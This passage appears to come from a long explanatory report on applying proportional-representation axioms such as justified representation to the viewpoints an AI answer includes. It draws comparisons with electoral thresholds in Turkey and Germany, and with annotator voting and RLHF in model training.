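To prove that the method works, suppose it left out a group of 20 people who all support the same statement. In every round, at least 20 uncovered people supported that statement, so the method must have picked one that covered at least 20 new people. Five rounds would then have covered at least 100 people, leaving nobody to form the group.

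The same reasoning protects somewhat smaller groups. If the method left out a cohesive group of 17, its five rounds would have covered at least 85 people, leaving at most 15, too few to include the whole group. So with 100 people and 5 places, the greedy method protects cohesive groups of 17 or more, although the axiom only covers groups of 20 or more. A group of 16 can still be left out, because six groups of that size fit into a population of 100 and there are only five places. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with a lower threshold of this kind, known in elections as the Droop quota.

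### Groups entitled to several places

JR does not require that a large group get more than one place. Aziz and colleagues illustrate this with 100 voters and 3 seats. One voter approves only candidate c, another approves only d, and the other 98 approve both a and b. The greedy method elects a (or b), c and d, so candidates approved by only one voter each take two of the three seats. An AI answer that divided its space this way would be an extreme case of false balance.

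Their remedy, extended justified representation (EJR), scales up the same claim. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) calls a group ℓ-cohesive if it has at least ℓ·n/k members and they all accept at least ℓ statements in common. EJR requires that at least one member of every such group accept at least ℓ of the statements in the answer. In the committee example, a group needs 67 voters to claim two seats, so the 98 voters must get both a and b.

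Proportional approval voting, a method from the 1890s, always satisfies EJR. Each person adds 1 point to an answer's score for the first statement in it that they accept, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the highest-scoring answer wins. In the committee example, a, b and c score 98 × 1.5 + 1 = 148, while a, c and d score 100. Finding the best answer can take impractically long when there are many statements, but *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (2024) describes a quicker method that still satisfies EJR. The method starts from any answer and swaps one statement for another as long as each swap raises the score by enough.

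The choice of method makes a large difference to small groups. These are the places that each group gets in the euthanasia example:

| Method | Broad right (51) | Sanctity of life (22) | Pressure on disabled people (15) | No lethal injection (8) | Families decide (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy approval voting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

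Only the top row violates JR. The greedy answer violates EJR, because 51 people who share five statements are entitled to two places. Proportional approval voting gives a third place to the majority rather than to the group of 8, because a third majority statement still adds 51/3 = 17 points. When places are scarce, giving the majority more weight leaves out small groups.

Another weakness of both axioms is that one satisfied member can be enough for a whole group. Suppose three of the 22 people who believe in the sanctity of life also accept one of the majority's statements. The remaining 19 are below the threshold, so an answer may leave out their view and still satisfy JR. The 2024 paper therefore measures how many members of each qualifying group accept something in the answer. It shows that the greedy method guarantees at least n/k², rounded up. With 100 people and 5 places, that is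 4 members out of a group of 20, which is better than one but still only a fifth of the group.

### Writing new statements

Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can write any statement, including one that a group might agree on even though none of its members has thought of it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended JR to this case by using a language model to predict how highly a person would rate a statement and to write statements that a given number of people would rate highly.

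They also strengthened the axiom to balanced justified representation (BJR), which assigns each person to one statement in the answer so that each statement stands for n/k people, rounded up or down. An answer fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while all of them rate their assigned statements below that level. In the euthanasia example, one statement can no longer stand for all 51 people in the majority. It covers only 20 of them, which leaves 31 with a valid complaint, so the majority must have at least two places.

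Fish and colleagues assume that each statement expresses a complete viewpoint and that each person wants one statement that captures their own viewpoint well. They argue that letting people add up their partial agreement with several statements would produce vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little about what anyone thinks.

The procedure resembles the greedy method. In each round it looks for a statement that some n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible, adds it, and removes the n/k people who like it best. As a side effect, small groups can end up sharing a statement. Once the larger groups have theirs, the people left over may have little in common, and the procedure then looks for the statement that 20 of them can best agree on.

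The guarantee depends on how many people's opinions the model can consider at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee even plain JR, however often it runs the model, if the model can only write statements for groups of up to (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people. With 100 people (n) and 5 places (k), that limit is 16. The proof relies on contrived cases in which a huge number of narrowly popular statements make a few broadly popular ones hard to find. If opinions have some structure, a random sample of people is enough, and its size need not grow with the population.

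#### The abortion trial

A later version of the paper reports a trial from August 2024. The researchers asked 100 US residents, selected to match the country by gender and 2020 presidential vote, to write about abortion at length. OpenAI's GPT-4o then helped produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

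A new sample of 100 people rated how well each statement captured their own view. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one person rated theirs below "well".

The procedure accounts for only part of these impressive figures. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked it for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the full procedure. Choosing the assignments after seeing the ratings also inflates the results for both sets of statements.

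One of the statements that GPT-4o wrote on its own called for criminalising abortion in all cases. Five people rated it "exceptionally" and gave a lower rating to the statement the full procedure had assigned them. They were the largest group with a common complaint about the full procedure's five statements, well short of the 20 people needed for a violation. The largest such group for GPT-4o's own set had nine people. The researchers could only test each set against the other's statements, so a larger group might have preferred a statement that nobody wrote.

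The model's predictions of how people would rate a statement were also off by 0.93 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on one another's statements as well, and adopting the model's set only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

### Paying for space by the word

When room is measured in places, a six-word statement takes up as much of it as a sixty-word one. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replace the number of places with a budget of B words. A statement of c words uses c/B of the budget, so a group needs that share of the population, or c·n/B out of n people, to claim it. In a 300-word answer, a group needs a tenth of the population to claim a 30-word statement.

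| Length of statement | 100-word answer | 300-word answer | 1,000-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 15% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 30 words | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 60 words | 60% | 20% | 6% |

This version suits chatbots well, because developers and users control the length of an answer more directly than the number of views in it. However, it sets the highest threshold for the groups that people understand least, a consequence the paper does not discuss. A familiar view such as "abortion is murder" can be stated in a few words. A small religious community whose reasons most readers don't know may need 60 words to make a similar point intelligible, so it has to be several times larger to qualify.

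Boehmer and colleagues explain why they keep the balance requirement with a simple case in which nine people hold an opinion and one person holds the opposite. An answer contains one statement of each view, and each statement takes up a tenth of the word budget. This answer gives both views equal space, yet it would pass without the balance requirement, which makes statements of the majority's opinion take up nine-tenths of the budget. The unbalanced answer resembles the matched pair of comments that misled Koehler's readers about how far economists agreed.

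The researchers also worked out that when the language model makes mistakes, their guarantee covers only groups that are larger than c·n/B by some factor. This factor grows as the model gets worse at finding statements that many people support, so an unreliable model raises the threshold even if nobody chose to raise it.

In tests with GPT-4o, the method did better than four simpler approaches on both satisfaction and proportionality for all four sets of opinions, which came from drug reviews and an online consultation about improving a city.

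### Ranking comments about campus protests

Social media companies and news sites choose which comments to show at the top of a page, and they usually want to promote engagement or civility as well as representation. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how much requiring JR interferes with such goals. They used two sessions on Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. About 300 people took part in each session, and the ten questions concerned campus protests and the right to assemble. The researchers selected eight comments per question, so JR's guarantee applied only to groups of about 38 or more.

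The researchers compared three ways of scoring comments. One counted approvals. Another, called diverse approval, took the lowest of a comment's approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third used Google's Perspective software to detect qualities such as curiosity and respect in the text.

| Scoring method | Participants who accepted none of the 8 comments | The same, with JR required |
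|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 18% | 5% |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% |
| Perspective | 4% | 2% |

Surprisingly, diverse approval broke JR on half of the questions, even though it is meant to bridge divides. The researchers suggest that it may favour moderate comments and neglect people with stronger views. Requiring JR improved results for all three political groups without using anyone's political label, which helps companies that can't or shouldn't collect that information.

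Requiring JR lowered scores only slightly. The best unrestricted selections scored 1.05 times as high as the JR selections on approvals, 1.06 times on diverse approval and 1.18 times on Perspective's measure. Even the 1.18 figure overstates the effect of requiring JR, because Perspective's top comments already satisfied it on every question. That loss must have come from the approximate method the researchers used to make the selections.

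At most two comments per question were enough to satisfy JR, which left six places free. It is reassuring that JR took up so few places, but this also shows that it is a weak requirement when opinions fall into a few large camps. In theory, with diverse approval and eight places, requiring JR could in the worst case cut the score to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. The Remesh results also rely on guesses, because each participant voted on only a few comments and software inferred the rest of their votes.

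### Consulting simulated people at answer time

Surveying the public before every answer would be impossible, so some researchers want to ask simulated people instead. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, a 2026 proposal, calls this simulation-augmented generation. When a user asks what people ought to do or think, the model picks a suitable population and puts the question to simulations of individual members. It combines their replies and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is.

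Running thousands of simulations for each question would be slow and expensive. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows how to consult only k of them (ten, for example) while keeping a guarantee similar to JR. A group of at least ℓ·n/k people who agree closely enough is entitled to ℓ of the k replies. A small model first predicts roughly where each simulated person stands on the question. An algorithm then chooses k people in proportion to those predictions, and only they give full replies.

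The researchers prove that a fairly small pool of simulations can represent an enormous population if the guarantee is loosened slightly. With ten places and a slack of 3 percentage points, a group needs 13 per cent of the population rather than 10. They say about 9,000 simulations would then be enough for 8 billion people. Their formula gives about 16,000 for those settings, and 9,000 only if the slack is 4 points, but either number is tiny compared with the world's population. The proof assumes that the simulations are faithful to the people they represent.

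In tests on political questions and on personal dilemmas from Reddit, the method met its standard more often than random selection or ordinary clustering for every k from 3 to 10, but its success rate fell as k rose. The researchers suspect this is because a larger k means representing smaller groups, which prediction errors can easily obscure. If so, developers can't lower the threshold just by adding places, because the model's predictions also have to be accurate enough to detect the smaller groups.

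The tests compared the chosen replies with those of the whole simulated pool, not with the opinions of real people. Kraiczy and colleagues also leave merging the ten replies into one answer for later work. Even if the ten replies include a minority's view, the model could still drop it when writing the final text.

A developer could apply a similar rule during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Some researchers want to replace the usual single standard of a good answer with several, each reflecting different people's preferences. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to reduce many people's rankings of answers to k rankings. They proved that the k rankings can always preserve how often people place an answer near the top. For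 example, if a third of people have an answer in their top five, at least one of three rankings can have it there too. The same is not always possible for comparisons between two answers. Three rankings may not be enough to respect every preference for one answer over another that a third of people share.

### Who chooses the number of places

JR replaces an arbitrary percentage with a number of places, which can be just as arbitrary. *Generative Social Choice* fixes the number in advance, although Fish and colleagues suggest that an organiser could produce sets of several sizes and keep the one that fits opinion best. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) likewise describes the task as finding a representative set of ideas of "a predetermined size k". If a word budget is used instead, the decision falls to whoever sets the budget.

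In practice, that person may be a product designer thinking about phone screens. If the designer cuts the standard answer from five points to three, the threshold rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, even if nobody mentions minorities. The effects are severe in very short answers, such as OpenAI's sample answers on contested questions, which have two places. JR would guarantee inclusion in such an answer only to a group with at least half the population. If opinion splits 63 to 37, an answer could give both places to the 63 per cent and still satisfy JR. The greedy method would avoid this, because its threshold for two places is just over a third.

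When there is only one place to fill, a group must include everyone to meet the threshold. Justified representation therefore offers dissenters no protection when an AI agent takes a single action on behalf of a group. If an agent ordered one pork dish for a hundred people, the four who don't eat pork would have no claim against it.

At the other extreme, a sect of 3,000 people in a country of 60 million would need an answer with 20,000 places. At 30 words each, that would be 600,000 words, so adjusting k cannot get a group this small into an answer that anyone would read.

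A developer could also choose k to get a particular result. Someone who wants to exclude a group of 12 per cent can settle on eight places, which puts the line at 12.5 per cent, and say that eight is a sensible length. The best safeguard is probably to fix the number of places or words before looking at the opinions, and to use the same number for all similar questions. The population needs to be fixed in the same way. Revel and colleagues leave open whether it should include everyone on a platform or only the people who saw a given post.

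Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that every method of summarising public opinion contains assumptions about representativeness, which are "rarely clearly explicit". JR's assumptions are easier to state, because the main two are the numbers n and k, and a developer can publish both. Anyone who thinks five places are too few can object and work out which groups would gain from a sixth.

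### Dissenters who disagree with one another

JR protected 22 people but allowed the euthanasia answer to ignore 27 others, because those 27 were split among three different views. In a more extreme case, 49 people could reject the majority's position for 49 different reasons, and none of them would have a claim to representation.

This is defensible because places in an answer hold statements, and no single statement would satisfy all 49 people. Giving them a place would mean choosing one person's view and leaving out the other 48. But it is also unfair to people who have had no chance to organise. A political party or a church teaches its members a common way to express their view. People who have independently come to doubt a policy have no shared wording, even if there are more of them.

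Whether dissenters count as a cohesive group depends on which statements are available. All 49 people might accept "I disagree with the majority, though not for the usual reasons", which would make them cohesive. A system that writes new statements can look for this kind of common ground, but one that picks from existing comments can't. However, the only statement broad enough for everybody may be too vague to be informative. A developer can make almost any collection of dissenters cohesive by allowing vaguer statements, or break up almost any group by requiring more specific ones. BJR partly deals with this by using ratings of how well a statement captures a person's view, because people will rate a vague statement low.

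### People or ideas

Stray and colleagues chose the two sides of each issue by hand, and they acknowledge that people may argue about who counts as a side. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem with fringe views, but they can discuss each article, while a chatbot has to respond to whatever question comes next.

The researchers suggest using justified representation (JR) to decide which sides to include, and call this "one defensible answer" to that question. Software would pick k positions from the opinions of a population of n people, so that every cohesive group of at least n/k people gets proportional representation. The system would then look for the answer with maximum equal approval, the one that these sides approve of equally and as highly as equality allows. The process could run automatically in countries where nobody has yet drawn up a list of issues and sides, but the researchers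 have not tested it.

Supporters of the criterion most like that it represents people rather than ideas. A position is included if enough people hold it, so nobody at an AI company has to judge whether it is plausible. This is attractive on questions of value, since a company's staff have no special authority on whether, for example, euthanasia is wrong.

Justified representation is a poor rule for questions of fact. An answer with ten places would have to include a factual error that a tenth of the population believed, however strong the evidence against it. Stray and colleagues avoid much of this problem by restricting their study to disputes about values. They also hypothesize that people will object to misleading arguments and so make answers more accurate.

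JR does not depend on the content of views, so it also protects harmful ones. If 20 people in 100 share a cruel opinion, JR gives them the same guarantee as any other 20. Stray and colleagues mostly accept this. They argue that a dangerous idea is no longer fringe once enough people believe it to create a recognisable controversy, and that a faction shut out of democratic processes is likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence.

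The axiom does not include that exception, so a developer would have to add it by removing certain statements from the list of candidates before counting. People who support a banned statement would keep any claim to a place based on another statement they all accept. For example, a group that wants the state to kill disabled people could not have that demand included. But if its members made up a fifth of the population and all agreed that the state spends too much on care, an answer with five places would have to include a statement that at least one of them accepts.

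## Electoral thresholds: seats, legal minimums and wasted votes

Justified representation ties the size a group needs to the number of places in an answer. Similarly, in parliaments elected by proportional representation, a party too small to win one seat gets nothing. The natural threshold is the vote share a party needs to win a seat, given the limited number of seats. Many countries add a legal threshold, a minimum share below which a party gets no seats even if its votes would otherwise win it dozens. A developer who leaves out every view held by fewer than 5 per cent of people imposes the equivalent of a legal threshold.

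### The share that guarantees a seat

Turkey and the Netherlands use the D'Hondt method to allocate seats. Officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and if there are M seats, the M highest results win one each.

Suppose a party with a share v of the vote wins nothing. Every winning result must then be at least v, so a rival with s seats must have at least s × v of the vote. The rivals hold all M seats between them, so together they have at least M × v. Adding the losing party's own share gives

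(M + 1) × v ≤ 1.

A party whose share is above 1/(M + 1) is therefore guaranteed a seat. The n/k threshold in justified representation is slightly higher.

| Seats or places | Share that guarantees a seat: more than 1/(M + 1) | The n/k line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 150 | 0.662% | 0.667% |

The difference is negligible in a parliament but large in a short answer.

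A party with a share below either figure can still win a seat if the other votes are scattered, unless a legal threshold excludes it. Germany had no legal threshold when it elected 96 members of the European Parliament in 2024. A share of 1/97, or 1.03 per cent, would have guaranteed a seat, but several parties won one with about 0.6 per cent.

The Dutch House of Representatives comes close to a purely natural threshold. The whole country votes as one constituency for 150 seats, and a party needs 1/150 of the valid votes, about 0.67 per cent or roughly 70,000 votes, to enter. Dutch law sets this minimum, so a party just below it can't win a leftover seat, but the minimum is no higher than one seat's share of the vote.

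Germany's 5 per cent threshold is much further from the natural threshold. With 630 seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, 0.16 per cent of the vote would guarantee a seat, so the legal threshold is about 32 times as high. Turkey required 10 per cent from 1983 until 2022, when it lowered the threshold to 7 per cent.

### Wasted votes in Turkey

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008) arose from the November 2002 election in Şırnak, a Turkish province with three seats. The pro-Kurdish party DEHAP won 45.95 per cent of the province's votes, when just over 25 per cent would normally have guaranteed a seat. It got none because its 6.22 per cent of the national vote was below the national threshold. The conservative AKP took two seats with 14.05 per cent of the local vote, and an independent took the third with 9.69 per cent. On these figures, DEHAP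 would have won at least two seats without the threshold.

DEHAP's supporters made up almost half of one population and about a sixteenth of another. As with India's Jains, the choice of population affected them more than changing the threshold by a few points would have.

Votes for parties that win no seats are usually called wasted votes. In Turkey in 2002, 45.3 per cent of votes, or about 14.5 million, were wasted. Only two of the 18 parties passed the 10 per cent threshold. Five others won between 5 and 10 per cent each, for a combined 36.5 per cent. If people had voted the same way, a 5 per cent threshold would have let in all five and cut the wasted share to about 9 per cent.

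The seats those votes might have won went to the successful parties. The AKP won 34 per cent of the vote and 66 per cent of the seats. Most of that difference came from the threshold, because the AKP had 64 per cent of the votes cast for the two parties that passed it.

An AI answer can inflate the largest view in the same way. If the answer leaves out the views of 45 per cent of people and fills the space with the rest, a view held by a third of people could take up nearly two-thirds of the text.

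The share of votes a threshold wastes also depends on how divided voters are and how parties respond. The same 10 per cent rule wasted 19.4 per cent of votes in 1987, 0.5 per cent in 1991 and 13.1 per cent in 2007. If eleven parties had equal support, all of them would miss a 10 per cent threshold. A developer who picks a percentage therefore can't know how many people it will exclude without checking how opinion divides on each question.

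### Germany's 9,529 votes

In February 2025 the BSW, a party the politician Sahra Wagenknecht had founded a year earlier, won 4.981 per cent of the party-list votes in Germany's federal election, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). The same office's detailed count, *Korrekturen zum endgültigen Ergebnis im Bundesgebiet*, gives the party 2,472,947 of 49,649,512 valid votes. That was 9,529 votes short of the 2,482,476 needed for five per cent, or about one voter in 5,200. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung der Bundestagswahl* (2026) reports that no party had ever missed the Bundestag so narrowly.

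The official margin assumes the total number of valid votes stays the same. If the extra votes came from ballots that officials had wrongly rejected, the total would rise too, and the BSW would need 10,031 of them.

If the BSW had passed the threshold, it would have won about 35 seats. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats won 328 of the 630 seats, but would then have had about 310, six short of a majority. Rath (2026) points out in *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt* that the two could form a government together only because the BSW missed the threshold. Parties that won no seats received 13.7 per cent of the votes. The SSW, which is exempt from the threshold because it represents national minorities, won a seat with 76,138 votes.

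The BSW asked for a recount. It argued that officials had credited some of its votes to a party with a similar name, Bündnis Deutschland, and had overlooked other valid ballots. Corrections between the provisional and final results had already given it 4,277 more votes. The *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025), from the Bundestag's election review committee, recommended rejecting the request, and the Bundestag did so on 18 December 2025.

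Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then unanimously dismissed the party's complaint as inadmissible, so there will be no recount. The order was dated 20 October 2026 and published on 18 November. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the judges said the complainants had not described concretely enough any error that would have changed the distribution of seats. The BSW's own projection of about 33,000 possibly miscounted votes did not persuade them.

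That decision concerned evidence of miscounting and did not settle whether the 5 per cent rule is fair. Some voters objected to the rule itself, but when the Bundestag examines such objections, it leaves the constitutionality of election law to the Constitutional Court.

Germany counted almost 50 million ballots, and people still disputed whether the BSW had reached the 5 per cent threshold. An AI developer would usually have only a survey, which would need about five million randomly chosen respondents to distinguish 4.981 per cent from 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

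### What courts have accepted

Two DEHAP candidates from Şırnak argued that Turkey's threshold violated the right to free elections under the European Convention on Human Rights. In July 2008 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by 13 votes to 4. It accepted that Turkey was pursuing a legitimate aim by trying to prevent "excessive and debilitating parliamentary fragmentation" and so make governments more stable.

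The judges then considered whether 10 per cent, the highest threshold in Europe, was proportionate to that aim. Among the other member states with proportional systems, Liechtenstein required 8 per cent, and Russia and Georgia required 7. A third of the states used 5 per cent, 13 used less and seven had no threshold. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, had recommended no more than 3 per cent for well-established democracies.

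The court agreed that a 10 per cent threshold was generally excessive. It still found no violation, partly because economic and political crises had helped produce the unusual result in 2002. It also noted that Turkey's Constitutional Court guarded against the threshold's excessive effects, and that small parties had found ways around the rule.

That last reason conflicts with the threshold's purpose, because a threshold does little to prevent fragmentation if small parties can get into parliament anyway. The judges acknowledged this conflict and criticised the rule for pushing parties into "stratagems" that made elections less transparent. Their judgment shows how much freedom European states have to choose a threshold, but it does not establish that 10 per cent, or any other figure, is right.

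In 1968 Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that gave seats in a constituency only to candidates who reached the number of votes cast divided by the number of seats. In a constituency with four seats, the rule excluded anyone below 25 per cent. Justified representation uses the same figure, n/k, to guarantee a place to larger groups. The court held that the Turkish rule was likely to hinder the representation of all currents of thought. In 1995 it upheld the national threshold of 10 per cent but struck down a 25 per cent threshold within provinces.

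Germany's Constitutional Court has judged electoral thresholds by whether a parliament needs them to function. In November 2011 it struck down the country's 5 per cent threshold for European Parliament elections, and in February 2014 the 3 per cent threshold that replaced it. Unlike the Bundestag, the European Parliament doesn't have to supply a government with a stable majority. The judges saw too little evidence that more small parties would stop it from working, so they would not accept the unequal treatment of votes.

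The court ruled differently in February 2024, when it rejected a challenge to a 2018 EU Council decision on European elections (Kohn, 2024, *On the Threshold to a new electoral law*). Table.Media's *Federal Constitutional Court* (2024) reports that the measure would require a threshold of 2 to 5 per cent in Germany. Every member state must approve it before it can take effect. The judges were reviewing an EU measure, not a threshold that German legislators had chosen, so the earlier argument about purpose still partly holds.

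In July 2024 the same court ruled on the Bundestag's threshold. Under the old law, a party with less than 5 per cent of the vote still received its proportional share of seats if it won at least three constituencies. Die Linke, a left-wing party, got 39 seats this way in 2021 with 4.9 per cent. Legislators abolished the exception in 2023, which put the CSU at risk. The CSU stands only in Bavaria, where its sister party, the CDU, does not compete, and it had won 5.2 per cent of the national vote in 2021.

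The court's summary, *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), explains that a 5 per cent threshold is still a suitable way to keep parliament working. But the judges decided by 7 votes to 1 that the 2023 version went further than necessary, because it excluded a party whose members would sit in a joint group with another party's even if the two together had at least 5 per cent of the vote. The court restored the three-constituency exception until legislators write a new rule, and left them free to change the threshold in other ways.

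The same reasoning supports counting everyone who accepts a statement, as justified representation does, instead of counting each group separately.

### How parties and voters avoid the line

Under a legal threshold, a small change in support matters a lot near the line and hardly at all far below it. A Dutch party that passes its threshold gains one seat out of 150, while the BSW would have gained about 35 out of 630. Even a natural threshold creates a large jump in a short AI answer, because the smallest possible gain is a whole place, which is a fifth of the text in an answer with five equal places. Developers can make the jump smaller by giving a small group a clause instead of a paragraph.

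Turkish parties found two ways around the country's electoral threshold. In 1991 the pro-Kurdish HEP ran its candidates on the list of a larger social-democratic party, won 18 seats and then left to sit under its own name. In 2007 its successor, the DTP, ran its candidates as independents, who did not have to meet the threshold. More than twenty of them won seats with about 2.23 per cent of the national vote, then regrouped as a party after the election.

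Some countries set a higher threshold for coalitions to discourage tiny parties from sharing a list just to get past it. When the European court compared these rules in 2008, Poland required 8 per cent from any coalition, and the Czech Republic added 5 points for each member party. The German court also distinguished an alliance formed only to win seats from the long-standing cooperation of the CDU and CSU.

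Voters also adapt to the threshold. Some abandon a small party they like because they expect it to fail, which makes it more likely to fail. Others vote for their preferred party's likely coalition partner because it is close to the threshold. The threshold therefore changes the support it was meant to measure, and a party with a low result may have more sympathisers than its vote share suggests.

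In *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025) studied how to reduce wasted votes by letting voters name a replacement party or rank several. They compared ways of counting these ballots, using data they collected during the 2024 European election in France, and found three rules particularly attractive. One, Direct Winners Only, keeps the parties that meet the threshold on first choices and transfers everyone else's vote to one of them. Another, the single transferable vote, removes the weakest party, transfers its votes and repeats until every remaining party meets the threshold.

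The choice between Direct Winners Only and the single transferable vote can decide whether a minority's statement is kept. The 100 people who read statements about euthanasia divided 51, 22, 15, 8 and 4. With a threshold of 10 per cent, Direct Winners Only would eliminate both the statement rejecting lethal injections, which 8 people chose, and the statement leaving the matter to families, which 4 chose. The single transferable vote would eliminate the statement with 4 votes first. If all four of its supporters named the statement about lethal injections as their second choice, that statement would then have 12 votes and pass the threshold.

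A developer could collect second choices in a survey at little extra cost. This would reduce the number of people who find nothing acceptable in the answer.

### Whether answers need to be governable

The main defence of legal thresholds is that a parliament must usually support a government and pass laws as well as reflect opinion, and a party with a few seats can demand large concessions for its votes. The European court's account of Turkey in the 1970s describes a series of fragile coalitions in which small parties had disproportionate influence on policy. The Netherlands manages without a high threshold, but fragmentation can make it slow to form a government. Its voters elected 17 parties to parliament in March 2021, and the next government took office 299 days later.

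A chatbot's answer doesn't have this problem. If it includes a sentence about the sect that rejects any medical step that might shorten life, readers can reject the sect's view and still use the rest of the answer. A developer who wants a fixed threshold would therefore need another justification under the reasoning of the German rulings of 2011 and 2014.

In *ÖDP v. Turkey*, the European court upheld a rule that denied state funding to a party with too few votes. A dissenting opinion, available through Lexploria, objected that government stability, the reason accepted in the Şırnak case, clearly could not justify this rule. Funding a small party doesn't give it a seat it could use to block anything. Mentioning a small group in an answer is more like funding a party than seating one, although the dissent's view did not prevail.

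For AI outputs, the reader's limited attention is probably the best substitute for governability as a reason to set a threshold. A person who asks about euthanasia may read an answer with five viewpoints carefully but skim one with twenty. Leaving some viewpoints out can therefore help the reader, even when the software could easily include them.

But limited attention is a reason to limit the number of views or words, and a fixed percentage does that badly. If each person holds one view, a threshold of 5 per cent could admit twenty views or none. When opinion splits 90, 4, 3 and 3 per cent, only the majority's view qualifies, although three more sentences would cover everybody. When 25 groups have 4 per cent each, no view qualifies. A limit of five places would work in both cases, and the natural threshold would then apply.

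The best argument for a fixed percentage is that each extra view takes time to read, even when there is room for it. If the benefit of including a view grows with the number of people who hold it, views below some share won't be worth reading. But that share would vary with the reader and the question, so the argument doesn't support 5 per cent for every answer. A legislator drafting a law on euthanasia has good reason to read about an objection from 1 per cent of the public, while someone who wants a two-sentence summary may not.

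Measurement error is a stronger reason for a small fixed minimum. Without one, bogus answers in an opt-in poll could lead an AI to include a view that almost nobody holds. The minimum should fall as the quality of the survey improves, and it shouldn't apply to a group whose existence is clear from other evidence, such as a census or the group's own publications.

A legal threshold is easier to justify when an AI system has to make one decision for everyone. If a thousand users must agree on an AI agent's instructions and each small faction can block them, they may never agree. Denying a veto to factions below a certain size would solve that problem, but it would also override the four diners who don't eat pork, so size can't be the only criterion.

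## The thresholds that training and summarising already impose

AI developers impose thresholds when they train a model, and some of these exclude groups of 20 or even 40 per cent. The thresholds follow from technical choices, such as how many people check each example or how strongly a formula penalises change, and there is little sign that anyone made those choices with minorities in mind. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, compare a model's training objective to a "hidden ballot box". Germany's 5 per cent rule, by contrast, is published law, so voters can look it up and parties can challenge it in court.

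### When annotators vote

Developers pay annotators to label examples, for instance by marking whether a reply is offensive. Annotators often disagree, and developers commonly keep only the majority's label. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the developers of many prominent systems do this on purpose, treating the disagreement as noise.

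Suppose that 20 per cent of annotators find a certain kind of joke about religion offensive, and that five annotators picked at random vote on each joke. The minority's verdict becomes the label only if at least three of the five belong to the minority. If the minority makes up a share p of annotators, the chance of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A minority of 20 per cent wins the label 5.8 per cent of the time, and a minority of 40 per cent wins it about 32 per cent of the time. The table shows the rates for other numbers of annotators.

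| Minority's share of annotators | 1 annotator per example | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 9 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Extra annotators make labels more reliable when there is a correct answer, but they also shrink the minority's share of the labels. With enough annotators, a view that 49 per cent of people hold would almost never win the vote. The few labels that a small minority wins fall on examples at random, so a model will probably learn to ignore them as mistakes.

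The obvious remedy is to keep every rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each response got about three ratings on a five-point scale, and raters disagreed on the scores for about 85 per cent of the responses. The researchers then trained seven small models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling the disagreement.

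| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Some of the advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 ratings but only 1,761 responses. But averaging, which leaves only one score per response, did nearly as well, so the extra data can't be the full explanation.

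A less toxic model isn't necessarily more representative, and Ali and colleagues did not test whether minority views appeared more often in the output. They did find that men rated the same responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic. The first table gives shares of annotators, who may differ a good deal from the public.

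### How preference training amplifies a majority

Even if every rating survives, the next stage of training can remove the minority's answer. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other.
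3. The developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is β.

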